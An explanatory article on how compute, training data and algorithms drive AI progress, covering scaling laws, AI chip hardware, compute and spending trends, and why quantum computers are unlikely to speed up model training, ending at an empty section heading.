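# Are quantum computing and big data driving AI progress? How computing power, data and algorithms each contribute

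## The inputs to AI progress and how their effects are measured

The artificial intelligence (AI) systems behind chatbots and coding assistants have improved because developers use more computing power, more and better training data, and better algorithms. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) name the same three inputs in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science to which over 100 experts contributed. Computing power, or "compute", means the hardware, software and infrastructure that developers need to build and run a model. Better algorithms get more performance out of that compute and sometimes make new abilities possible. The data that models learn from includes text, images and, increasingly, examples generated by other AI models.

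Popular accounts often attribute the recent gains to quantum computers or "big data" instead. Checking that explanation takes some knowledge of how developers train a model and how researchers measure the result.

### Training a language model

Most of the evidence concerns large language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text as a series of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. A modern model has billions of them.

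Developers first collect text, remove duplicates and harmful material, and put the rest into a standard format. In pretraining, the model repeatedly receives a passage and assigns probabilities to the next token. The training program compares these with the actual next token, calculates how changing each parameter would make that token more probable, and adjusts every parameter slightly in that direction. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are no better than chance. After trillions of tokens, the model has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and much else that helps it predict the next token. According to Bengio and colleagues, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of AI chips, which are processors built for the arithmetic of neural networks.

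The resulting "base model" can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, which covers all the training that follows, developers train the model on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks and the training program adjusts it to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score may come from human judgements or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Once the model is in use, it needs computing power for every reply. This inference compute can be large if the model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

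Researchers disagree about how much of a finished model's ability comes from each stage. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that the many other techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of text. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use. Both can be right, since post-training needs a base model.

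### Measuring capability

An AI model's capability is how well it performs tasks. It is usually measured with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with an agreed scoring method. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of PhD-level science questions. The main weakness of benchmarks is that a high score may not carry over to real work. Some models were trained on the test questions, a problem called contamination. Others perform less well outside test conditions. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which an AI agent wrote working code that still needed a lot of human work on its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it.

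Each benchmark also covers only a narrow range of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the example of OpenAI's first two GPT models. Both would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although the second was much the more capable. At the other end, the far later o1 and o3 would both come close to full marks on the easy benchmark WinoGrande. To compare models across such distances, the researchers put all models and all benchmarks on one scale, with the formula

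score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope sets how fast scores rise around that point as capability increases. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known results, here 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. No model has to be tested on every benchmark, as long as many models have been tested on some of the same ones, just as examiners can compare pupils who sat different papers with some questions in common.

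The research group Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which by June 2026 drew on 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI set the index's arbitrary scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, so a gain of ten points is half the distance between those two models. When the index started, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of the tasks a model could complete, measured by how long they would take a person.

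The ECI's main weakness is that it combines many different skills into one number. In the scores of 16 September 2026, listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering. The index also has the faults of its benchmarks, so if a developer tunes a model to do well on popular tests, its ECI rises too.

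Pretraining loss is a more direct measure of what the first stage of training has achieved. Developers hold back some text from training and record the probability p that the model gives to each token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −ln p over all these tokens. If a model gave every correct token a probability of one quarter, its loss would be ln 4, or about 1.39. Many people instead quote the perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. In this example it is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both measures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes OpenAI's record of its own loss, which covers 13 models tested on one fixed set of text from the company's own code.

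Loss lets developers forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Its main weakness, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, is that it doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. The omission seems to be large. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download and whose base models had the same perplexity. Their ECI scores still rose over time, 52% as fast as those of the best downloadable reasoning models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for the leading companies' closed models.

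Loss figures from different companies are also hard to compare because they depend on the training data and on how each developer splits text into tokens, as Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Such a model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to some tokens that do occur.

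### Two formulas that connect the inputs

The first formula gives the amount of computation that pretraining needs:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training run. The 6 comes from counting operations. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and working out the adjustments takes about four operations more. A model with 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP by 2025. (Some models use only part of their parameters for any one token, and for these N counts only the part in use.)

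The second formula is a scaling law, which predicts the loss from the size of the model and the amount of data. The version that DeepMind published in 2022 with its model Chinchilla is the best known:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the pretraining loss. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is not perfectly predictable. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by limited data. The constants A and B set the scale of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Researchers estimate all five numbers by training many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitting the formula to the losses.

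As a hypothetical example, if α and β are both 0.3 and each penalty is 0.2, the model's loss is 0.4 above the floor E. Using ten times as many parameters takes ten times the compute and halves the first penalty to 0.1. The second penalty, which only more data can reduce, stays at 0.2, so the total is 0.3. If the developer instead uses the same compute to increase both parameters and tokens about 3.2 times, each penalty falls to about 0.14 and the total to 0.28. Returns therefore diminish quickly, and increasing both inputs together works better than increasing only one.

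Algorithms affect the scaling law through its constants rather than through a separate variable. A better model design can lower A or B, or raise an exponent, and cleaner training text can have a similar effect.

### Expressing better methods as compute

Compute is measured in FLOP and data in tokens, but algorithmic improvements have no natural unit, so researchers measure them by how much compute they save. If a new training method reaches the same result as the old one with a quarter of the training compute, its compute-equivalent gain is 4. Epoch AI calls this the "compute efficiency gain" and multiplies it by the training compute to get the effective compute. A run of 10^24 FLOP with the new method has an effective compute of 4 × 10^24 FLOP, because the old method would have needed that much to do equally well. If a second improvement has a gain of 3, and neither affects how well the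 other works, their combined gain is 12.

GPT-5 beat its predecessor GPT-4.5 on a range of benchmarks, although OpenAI probably trained it with less compute. Nobody outside the company can calculate the exact efficiency gain, because OpenAI has not published the compute figures.

A gain of 4 in a small experiment may not be a gain of 4 in a large training run. Improvements whose gain changes with the amount of compute are called scale-dependent. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates assume gains do not depend on scale, because they did not have enough data to test this. Distillation, the training of a small model on the output of a larger one, also complicates the measure. It makes the small model appear to need very little compute for its ability, partly because researchers usually don't count the compute used to train the larger model. As Epoch AI notes, distillation does not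 help anyone surpass the best existing model with the same compute.

The measure also misses some of what model research achieves. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, argue that the main value of better model designs has been to make very large training runs possible. Before those designs existed, training at that scale could break down or become hopelessly slow, and there is no sensible way to state how much compute an impossible run would have needed.

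Many studies use "algorithmic progress" for the whole fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, which can credit algorithms with gains that came from better training data. Compute, capability and release dates alone are not enough to separate the two sources. Epoch AI prefers "software progress" for the total and suspects that most of it comes from data. In the narrower and clearer usage, algorithmic progress means gains from architectures and training methods with the data held fixed, and software progress means those gains plus the gains from better data.

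### The claims inside the question

With these definitions, "are quantum computing and big data driving AI progress?" comes apart into claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that quantum computers contribute to AI progress. A quantum computer works with qubits, units of information that follow the laws of quantum mechanics, and it is far better suited to some problems than an ordinary computer. To matter for AI training, it would have to perform some of the roughly 6 × N × D operations that AI chips now perform, or make them unnecessary. It could also help indirectly, for instance by producing useful training data. In each case, the evidence would be a better or cheaper model than developers could have built with ordinary chips alone.

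Another claim is that the volume of data contributes to AI progress, which in the formulas means a larger D. The phrase "big data" spread through the computing industry from the 1990s as a name for collections too large for ordinary database software, such as sales records, website logs and sensor readings, which companies searched for patterns. A training corpus, by contrast, is assembled for a model to learn from, and its makers deliberately leave out a lot. Patel and Han describe OpenWebText, a public corpus from 2019 that contained only web pages Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, about 9 billion tokens after filtering. By 2025 the makers of public corpora such as UltraFineWeb could start from scrapes of the whole internet, but they also trained a separate program to predict which texts would improve a model. UltraFineWeb is both larger and more carefully chosen than OpenWebText,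 and only its larger size supports the claim about volume.

The formulas give reason to doubt the last claim, implied by the word "driving", that data or quantum hardware could advance AI independently of algorithms. With a fixed compute budget, training on more data (a larger D) requires a smaller model (a smaller N). How much the extra tokens help depends on B and β, which change with the training method and the quality of the text. Any estimate of how much data has contributed therefore holds only for particular methods and a particular amount of compute.

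## Computing power and specialised chips

Training compute is the most clearly documented of the quantities in the two formulas. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training today's five largest language models takes about 10,000 times as much compute as training the five largest did in 2020. Almost all of this training runs on AI chips, because a neural network's arithmetic is almost entirely matrix multiplication, and engineers know how to build hardware that does it very fast.

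### From neural networks to matrices

Inside a language model, a list of several thousand numbers stands for each token, and each layer of the model turns this list into a new one. To calculate one number of the new list, the computer multiplies every number of the old list by a parameter and adds up the products. If the old list is (2, 3) and the parameters are (0.5, −1), the result is 2 × 0.5 + 3 × (−1) = −2. The next number comes from the same old list and another row of parameters. With the row (4, 1) it is 2 × 4 + 3 × 1 = 11. The rows together form a grid, or matrix, W, and the whole step is

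y = W × x

where x is the old list and y the new one. In a layer that turns 10,000 numbers into 10,000 new ones, W holds 100 million parameters. The multiplication and addition for each one are the first two of the six operations in C ≈ 6 × N × D.

In training, the computer processes thousands of tokens together. It puts their lists into the columns of a second matrix, X, and calculates Y = W × X. To work out the adjustments, the training program goes back through the layers from last to first and does two more matrix multiplications at each. One gives the effect of every parameter on the loss. The other gives the effect of the layer's inputs on the loss, which the program needs for the layer before. Each takes as many operations as the original multiplication, and together they account for the remaining four.

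Between matrix multiplications, a model also performs simpler operations, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Without some operation of this kind, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer, but these operations make up very little of the arithmetic. Attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others in the passage, also consists largely of matrix multiplications.

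Each number in Y depends on one row of W and one column of X, and not on any other number in Y, so a machine with enough multipliers could calculate them all at the same time. An ordinary processor can calculate only a small share of them at once. It has at most a few hundred cores, and much of its circuitry is for running programs full of decisions, in which each instruction may depend on the one before. Designers of AI chips leave out most of that circuitry and use the space for multipliers.

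### How an AI chip works

The multipliers sit in matrix units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores. Each unit takes a small block from each of the two matrices, multiplies the blocks, and adds the result to a running total, while hundreds of other units do the same with other blocks. In Google's chip, the TPU, the multipliers form a large grid and each one passes its numbers to its neighbour, so the chip can fetch a number from memory once and use it a hundred times or more.

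Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Large training runs typically achieve between a third and a half of this peak, because the chip's matrix units stand idle when blocks of numbers don't fill them or arrive late. The largest known training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). At 40% of its peak, one H100 would need about 40,000 years to perform that many operations, and 100,000 of them would need just under five months.

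A chip can do more calculations per second when each number is stored in fewer bits. A multiplier for shorter numbers takes up less space, so more multipliers fit on the chip. Memory can also deliver twice as many numbers per second if each is half as long. As a rough rule, halving the bits doubles the throughput, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. The common number formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

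Shorter number formats reduce accuracy. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, and training consists of many tiny adjustments, which rounding can wipe out. Developers therefore keep the most sensitive quantities in longer formats. Epoch AI found that, in the past, a new format took three to four years to come into wide use. It also considers most of the easy gains used up by 2025, with little or no room for even shorter formats. Further gains in chip speed will have to come mainly from denser transistors and better designs.

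Multipliers are useful only if numbers reach them quickly enough, and memory has long been the slower part. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor and linked to it by thousands of short connections. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of this memory, which delivers about 3.3 terabytes per second. Because the chip can perform 10^15 operations per second, it has to perform about 300 operations for every byte it fetches to keep its matrix units busy.

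Training meets this condition easily because thousands of tokens share each parameter, but answering a single user does not. The model has to finish one token before it can start the next, so for each token the chip fetches every parameter from memory and uses it for only one multiplication and one addition. For a hypothetical model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each, an H100 needs about 21 milliseconds to read all the parameters and less than a tenth of a millisecond to do the arithmetic. Companies reduce this waste by serving many users at once, so that reading the parameters once produces a token for each user.

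Memory has also improved more slowly than computing speed, a problem engineers call the "memory wall". In an analysis of chips up to 2023 (copy in the Longterm Wiki), computing speed doubled about every 2.3 years, while memory capacity and bandwidth doubled about every four.

The last component is the links between chips, which matter because a large model doesn't fit on one chip. In training, each parameter typically needs about 16 bytes of memory for its value, its latest adjustment and running averages that keep the adjustments steady. A model with a trillion parameters therefore fills the memory of 200 H100s before it has processed any text. Developers split the model's matrices among the chips in a group and give each group a different part of the training text. The chips in a group exchange partial results many times during each training step, and all the groups combine their adjustments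 at the end of the step.

Traffic between chips needs special connections. Nvidia's link for the H100, NVLink, has seven times the bandwidth of PCIe 5.0, the standard connection inside ordinary computers. But the fastest links reach only across one server or one rack of servers, and beyond that the chips depend on a slower network. Because every group of chips must finish before the next step can begin, one slow or faulty chip can hold up tens of thousands of others. The size of the cluster developers can use in practice depends on software as well as on the links.

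### The growth of training compute and chip supply

The compute used to train frontier language models, the largest of their time, has grown about 5× a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 4× to 6×), doubling every 5.2 months. Developers now publish few figures, so these are mostly outside estimates, and the newest models may well have used more compute than Grok 4.

The world's supply of chips has grown more slowly. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has increased about 2.5× a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. It grew roughly 6× in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, point out that the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of chips. Nvidia had only just started to ship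 its next generation, Rubin, and Epoch AI notes that the company had recorded no revenue from it by July 2026.

These rates are for new chips. Epoch AI estimates that the total stock, which also includes earlier purchases, tripled in 2025. By the end of that year, the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips. Nvidia accounted for roughly half of the units and more than 66% of the computing power. All of these chips are conventional electronics. The 24 chip types for which Epoch AI has both sales and price data include Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips, but no quantum processors.

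Most chips for frontier models end up in very large data centers. Epoch AI compares sites with different hardware by expressing their computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would match it. In September 2024 the largest site was Colossus 1, owned by the company now called SpaceXAI, with 100,000 H100-equivalents. In November 2026 it was the same company's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with 1.5 million. Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that the computing power of the largest site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 2 could repeat the Grok 4 training run in about ten days if it worked on nothing else and reached 40% of its peak computing power, but several companies share the site.

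### More chips, better chips, longer runs

Developers can increase training compute by using more chips, using faster chips, or training for longer. Epoch AI examined 38 frontier language models and found that the length of training runs had grown about 1.4× a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 1.3× to 1.5×). The performance of a single chip has grown about 1.6× a year since 2015. Together, longer runs and faster chips would increase training compute 2.24× a year. For it to have grown 5× a year, the number of chips per run must have grown about 2.2× a year.

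Growth factors multiply, so their shares add up to 100% only on a logarithmic scale. Longer runs, for instance, account for ln 1.4 divided by ln 5, or about 21%, of the growth.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Period | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 2.2× (the remainder) | since 2020 | about 50% |
| Better chips | 1.6× | since 2015 | about 30% |
| Longer runs | 1.4× | since 2020 | about 20% |

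The split is rough. Epoch AI credits longer runs with about a third of the growth, but counts from 2018. The rates since 2020 give them at most 29%, using the most favourable ends of the confidence intervals (1.5× for length and 4× for the total). The figure for more chips is what remains after the other factors are accounted for, so it also includes any change in how fully developers used their chips. A direct count is lower, at 1.6× a year for the number of chips in leading AI supercomputers, according to Superintelligence's *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*, a newsletter account of an Epoch AI study.

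Another way to divide the same growth is between money and technology. The cost of training a frontier model has risen about 3.5× a year, and the performance that a dollar buys has risen 1.49× a year. Multiplied together, they give

3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2

which is close to the observed 5×. On a logarithmic scale, spending supplies about 76% (ln 3.5 divided by ln 5.2) and better value for money about 24%. Developers got most of the extra compute by paying for it.

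The close match is partly luck, because the rates cover different periods. The 5× rate starts in 2020 and the 1.49× rate in 2023, while Epoch AI gives no starting date for the 3.5× rate. But an older pair of estimates gives a similar split. Epoch AI found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months and their purchase cost every 13 months. These doubling times imply that higher spending accounted for about 69% (9/13) of the growth in performance.

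Spending accounts for a larger share here than more chips and longer runs do in the table, mainly because better chips also cost more. In constant dollars, Nvidia's recent GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016. It is also about 200 times as powerful, so each dollar buys about 37 times the performance.

### Why value for money improves in jumps

Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips rose by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. It divided the combined performance of all the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation, and fitted a curve to the 12 quarters. Until the middle of 2024, the improvement was only about 6% a year, because most of the money went to Nvidia's H100 and the closely related H200. Nvidia's Blackwell generation then took over, and performance per dollar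 roughly doubled each year. At the end of 2025, the GB300, a Blackwell chip, provided 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as the H100.

How much of the growth in compute comes from spending and how much from better chips therefore depends heavily on the year. If spending grows 3.5× in a year and performance per dollar rises 6%, the rise in performance per dollar supplies about 4% of the growth in compute. If performance per dollar doubles in that year, it supplies about 36%. Over longer periods the improvement has been slower than 49%, with performance per dollar doubling about every two and a half years since the early 2010s, or roughly 32% a year. Most of the recent gain came from a single change of generation, so the longer record is probably the better guide to the future.

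New chips also take time to affect AI models. Epoch AI found that, for leading chips from Nvidia's V100 onward, developers were still publishing frontier models trained on a chip a median of 3.9 years after its release. A training run may therefore use chips much older than the newest on sale.

Weaknesses in the data limit how far one can trust the 49%. The performance figures are peaks from the manufacturers' specifications, and real speed depends on memory, links between chips and software. The prices are also not fully comparable, because Epoch AI uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners for the TPU but what outside customers pay Nvidia for the H100. Google's TPU v6e delivers 5.9 times the H100's performance per dollar on this measure, partly because Google doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin.

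The data also leave out the gain from using shorter numbers. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in the format, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score. Training compute, however, counts operations regardless of how long the numbers are. When developers switch from 16 bits to 8, they get up to twice the FLOP per dollar without any change in this index, so the 24% share for better value is too low to the extent that it misses this gain.

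### Why the capacity to run agents grew faster

Raw computing power is an even poorer measure for AI agents, models that carry out long tasks in many steps, such as writing and testing a program. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that, in the year to mid-2026, the computing power of all AI chips sold to date, counted in 8-bit operations, grew 2.6×, while the amount of agent work these chips could support grew 4.6×. On average, each unit of computing power could therefore support almost 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

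For every token an agent produces, the chip has to read the model's parameters and the stored results for earlier tokens in the session. In a long session, these results can fill many gigabytes. SemiAnalysis, a firm that tests AI hardware, says that long conversations use up the fast memory, so operators have to move some of the data to slower memory or disks and bring it back efficiently. Epoch AI observes that bandwidth, rather than arithmetic, often limits how many users a chip can serve.

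For this reason, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by memory and chip-to-chip communication as well as FLOP per second. Newer chips look much better on this measure. An H100 server joins eight chips with Nvidia's fastest links, while a rack of GB200 or GB300 chips joins 72. Together, those 72 chips can hold a very large model and many long sessions. Newer chips account for most of the difference between 4.6× and 2.6×.

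Total memory bandwidth has also grown quickly. Epoch AI multiplied the number of chips shipped by the bandwidth of each type and found that the total had grown about 4.1× a year since 2022, with a range of 4.0× to 4.5×, and had reached some 70 million terabytes per second.

No single figure can describe computing capacity for all uses. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) explains that the balance an agent needs between arithmetic, memory bandwidth and memory capacity varies with the task, the model's design and how operators run it. An agent that controls a computer screen and a simple chatbot can put very different demands on the same chip. Better memory and links also speed up reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate many long attempts.

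### What the companies spend

AI companies have kept increasing their spending, which may account for most of the growth in compute. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. OpenAI's spending has grown about 3× a year.

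Only part of this money pays for training the next model. The rest goes to experiments and to serving customers, so a company's spending and its largest training run may grow at different rates. Chips and computing time made up 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies for which Epoch AI had a breakdown in January 2026.

OpenAI's physical capacity has kept pace with its budget. The company tripled the power capacity of its data centers in both 2024 and 2025. Since newer chips do more work per watt, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around 4× a year, faster than the world's total. A few leading companies can keep growing faster than the industry for some time, but not indefinitely, because other firms still hold much of the world's AI compute.

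### What could slow the growth

Longer training runs will probably stop contributing first. A developer who wants a model ready by a certain date can start early and train for longer, or start later with better chips and better methods. Suppose the developer has to settle on both at the start, and that together they improve at a continuous rate g per year. A run of T years that ends on the chosen date then has an effective compute proportional to

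T × e^(−g × T)

The first factor is the extra work that a longer run can do, and the second is the penalty for using older chips and methods. Their product is largest when the run length T is 1/g, where g is the combined yearly growth rate from better methods and chips. Epoch AI assumes that better methods contribute 3× a year and better chips 1.35×. That makes g ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Given the uncertainty in both rates, the range is 6.1 to 14.2 months.

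If the trend since 2020 continues, frontier runs would reach this length around May 2027, with a 90% confidence interval of August 2025 to September 2029. The limit is economic, and developers can ease it by adding new chips in the middle of a run, which Epoch AI believes is possible with some engineering effort. If run lengths stopped growing and nothing else changed, training compute would grow about 3.6× a year instead of 5×. Developers could make up the difference only by adding chips faster, which depends on chip supply.

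AI chip production has a few bottlenecks. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, whoever designs them. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the main shortages in 2025 were in high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor, rather than in processor silicon.

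Epoch AI found that AI chips already took more than 90% of all high-bandwidth memory in 2025, so chip makers can get hardly any more by outbidding other users and need memory companies to produce more. Prices rose sharply in early 2026, and that October Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, still treated this memory as the bottleneck. They used expected shipments through 2027 to estimate the maximum number of chips the industry could build.

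Companies also need electricity and buildings to run their chips. One AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven. By late 2025 the world's AI data centers had a power capacity of tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. Newer chips are more efficient. Nvidia's B200 (2024) does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100 (2020). But computation per dollar has improved at about the same rate, so the power needed for new chips still grows roughly in proportion to the money spent on them.

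The largest data centers now approach one gigawatt of power, and one that size takes about two years to build. Companies therefore have to commit to a site long before they know what models will require when it opens. Some of the next sites are already under construction. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, about two and a half times the capacity of Colossus 2.

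Money could also run short. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. After that, the five companies together would have to borrow, raise capital or draw on savings to keep building at the same pace. Because spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth in training compute, a limit on finance would matter more than a delay in the next generation of chips.

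Serving models to customers competes with training for the same hardware. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* describes a shortage as likely soon if current trends continue, especially for agents with long sessions. It predicts that the strongest models will become more expensive and that everyday users will shift to smaller ones. Companies may also work harder to serve models efficiently, which would free some chips for training.

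Epoch AI nevertheless expects the main trends to continue through 2030. Even if growth in frontier training compute slowed to 2.5× a year, the current rate for chip sales, compute would still increase almost a hundredfold in five years. At 5× a year, it would increase about 3,000-fold.

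## What a quantum computer would need to do to train an AI model

None of the growth that Epoch AI expects through 2030 depends on quantum computers. To help train an AI model, a quantum computer would need an algorithm that reaches the result in far fewer operations than AI chips need, because each of its operations takes much longer. *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), the report of an American workshop, says quantum hardware is unlikely to overtake ordinary hardware in the speed of basic operations.

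### Qubits, measurement and interference

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. The state of a qubit consists of two numbers called amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1, and in a superposition both are nonzero. Measuring the qubit gives a single bit and destroys the superposition. The probability of each result is the square of its amplitude.

A group of n qubits has one amplitude for every possible string of n bits, which makes 2^n amplitudes. With 300 qubits, that is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but a measurement still gives only 300 bits. A quantum computer can apply a calculation to a superposition of all inputs, but a measurement would then give the result for one random input. An ordinary computer can do the same by choosing an input at random. The popular idea that a quantum computer tries every answer at once and picks the best is therefore wrong.

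The useful difference is that amplitudes, unlike probabilities, can be negative and cancel out. One common operation turns a qubit that is 0 into one with amplitudes of about 0.71 for 0 and 0.71 for 1, so that either result is equally likely. It turns a qubit that is 1 into one with amplitudes 0.71 and −0.71. If the computer applies the operation twice to a qubit that starts as 0, the final amplitude for 1 is

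0.71 × 0.71 + 0.71 × (−0.71) = 0

and the qubit is certain to be 0 again. A coin tossed twice would still be random. This cancellation is called interference, and a quantum algorithm is a sequence of operations in which the amplitudes of wrong answers mostly cancel while those of right answers add up.

Researchers know how to arrange this for only some problems. *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (Babbush, McClean and colleagues, 2020) names factoring large numbers and simulating quantum systems such as molecules as the most compelling cases, with exponential speedups over known methods on ordinary computers. No known arrangement gives a useful speedup for multiplying ordinary matrices, which makes up almost all of the work in training. A quantum computer would have to work through the multiplications much as an ordinary chip does.

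### Why quantum operations are slow

Physical qubits are easily disturbed, and typically about one in a thousand operations on them fails. Long calculations need billions of operations, so engineers spread the information in one logical qubit over many physical ones. The machine repeatedly compares groups of physical qubits, which reveals errors without revealing the stored value, and an ordinary computer works out which errors probably occurred.

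Adding physical qubits lets the code correct more errors but also creates more places for errors to happen. Which effect wins depends on the physical error rate p. For the most common codes, the logical error rate is proportional to

(p / p_th)^((d + 1)/2)

where p_th is the threshold error rate and d, the code distance, measures how much protection the code gives. If p is below the threshold, a larger code reduces the logical error rate exponentially. If p is above it, a larger code makes matters worse.

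Checking qubits for errors takes time. Babbush and colleagues considered the surface code, the leading error-correcting code for qubits on a flat chip, with a distance of about 30. At that distance, one Toffoli gate, which flips a bit if two others are both 1, takes 5.5 × 30 rounds of checking at a microsecond each, or about 170 microseconds. A few transistors perform a comparable operation in well under a nanosecond.

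Arithmetic needs many such gates. Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023), in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, imagined a future machine with 10,000 logical qubits and a step time of 10 microseconds. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers would take 200 steps and occupy about 470 logical qubits, so the machine would have room for 21 multipliers. Together they would perform

(100,000 steps per second ÷ 200) × 21 = 10,500 multiplications per second

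At 10^4 operations per second, a quantum computer would take more than 10^15 years to complete the Grok 4 training run. One H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second, roughly 10^11 times as many. Even the quantum computer's speed here is optimistic, because the estimate ignores the time additions take and assumes any two qubits can interact directly.

### Solving equations with qubits

The best-known proposal for speeding up machine learning with a quantum computer is to solve systems of linear equations faster. These have the form A × x = b, where A is a known matrix, b is a known list of N numbers and x is the unknown list. Fitting a straight line to data, for example, means solving such a system. *Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations* (Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd, 2008) describes a quantum algorithm whose running time grows with a power of log N, while ordinary methods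 need time at least proportional to N. With a billion unknowns, the base-2 logarithm of N is about 30.

The algorithm starts with the numbers in b stored as the amplitudes of about 30 qubits. The matrix A stretches some directions more than others, and b is a sum of parts that lie along these directions. The algorithm uses interference to label each part with its stretch factor, divides the part by that factor, and then erases the labels. If A stretches one part by 2 and another by 4, the algorithm halves the first and quarters the second. This undoes the effect of A, leaving amplitudes proportional to x.

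"Read the fine print", a 2015 commentary by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, lists conditions for this to be useful. The computer must load the values in b into its qubits quickly. If those values sit in ordinary memory and have no special pattern, loading N of them takes about N steps, which cancels the gain. The computer must also apply A efficiently. Harrow and colleagues assumed a sparse matrix, one with mostly zeros, but the matrices in a language model are mostly dense. The condition number of A, the ratio between its largest and smallest stretch factors, must also be low, because the running time grows with it.

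Aaronson's last condition concerns the output, which is a quantum state rather than a list of numbers. *New Developments in Quantum Algorithms* (2010) gives an example of what one can learn from this state. If every unknown is either 1 or −1, measurements can estimate the fraction that are −1. But a trained model is the complete list of its parameters. Measuring the 30 qubits destroys the state and gives the position of only one entry among a billion, with large entries more likely to come up. Recovering the whole list would take at least a billion runs.

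Training a neural network is also not a linear system, because of the simple operations between its matrix multiplications, so the algorithm could at most take over a step within training. Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026) reported that Quantinuum and JPMorganChase had run the algorithm on real hardware with error-corrected qubits, though without full error protection throughout the calculation.

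### Loading the training data

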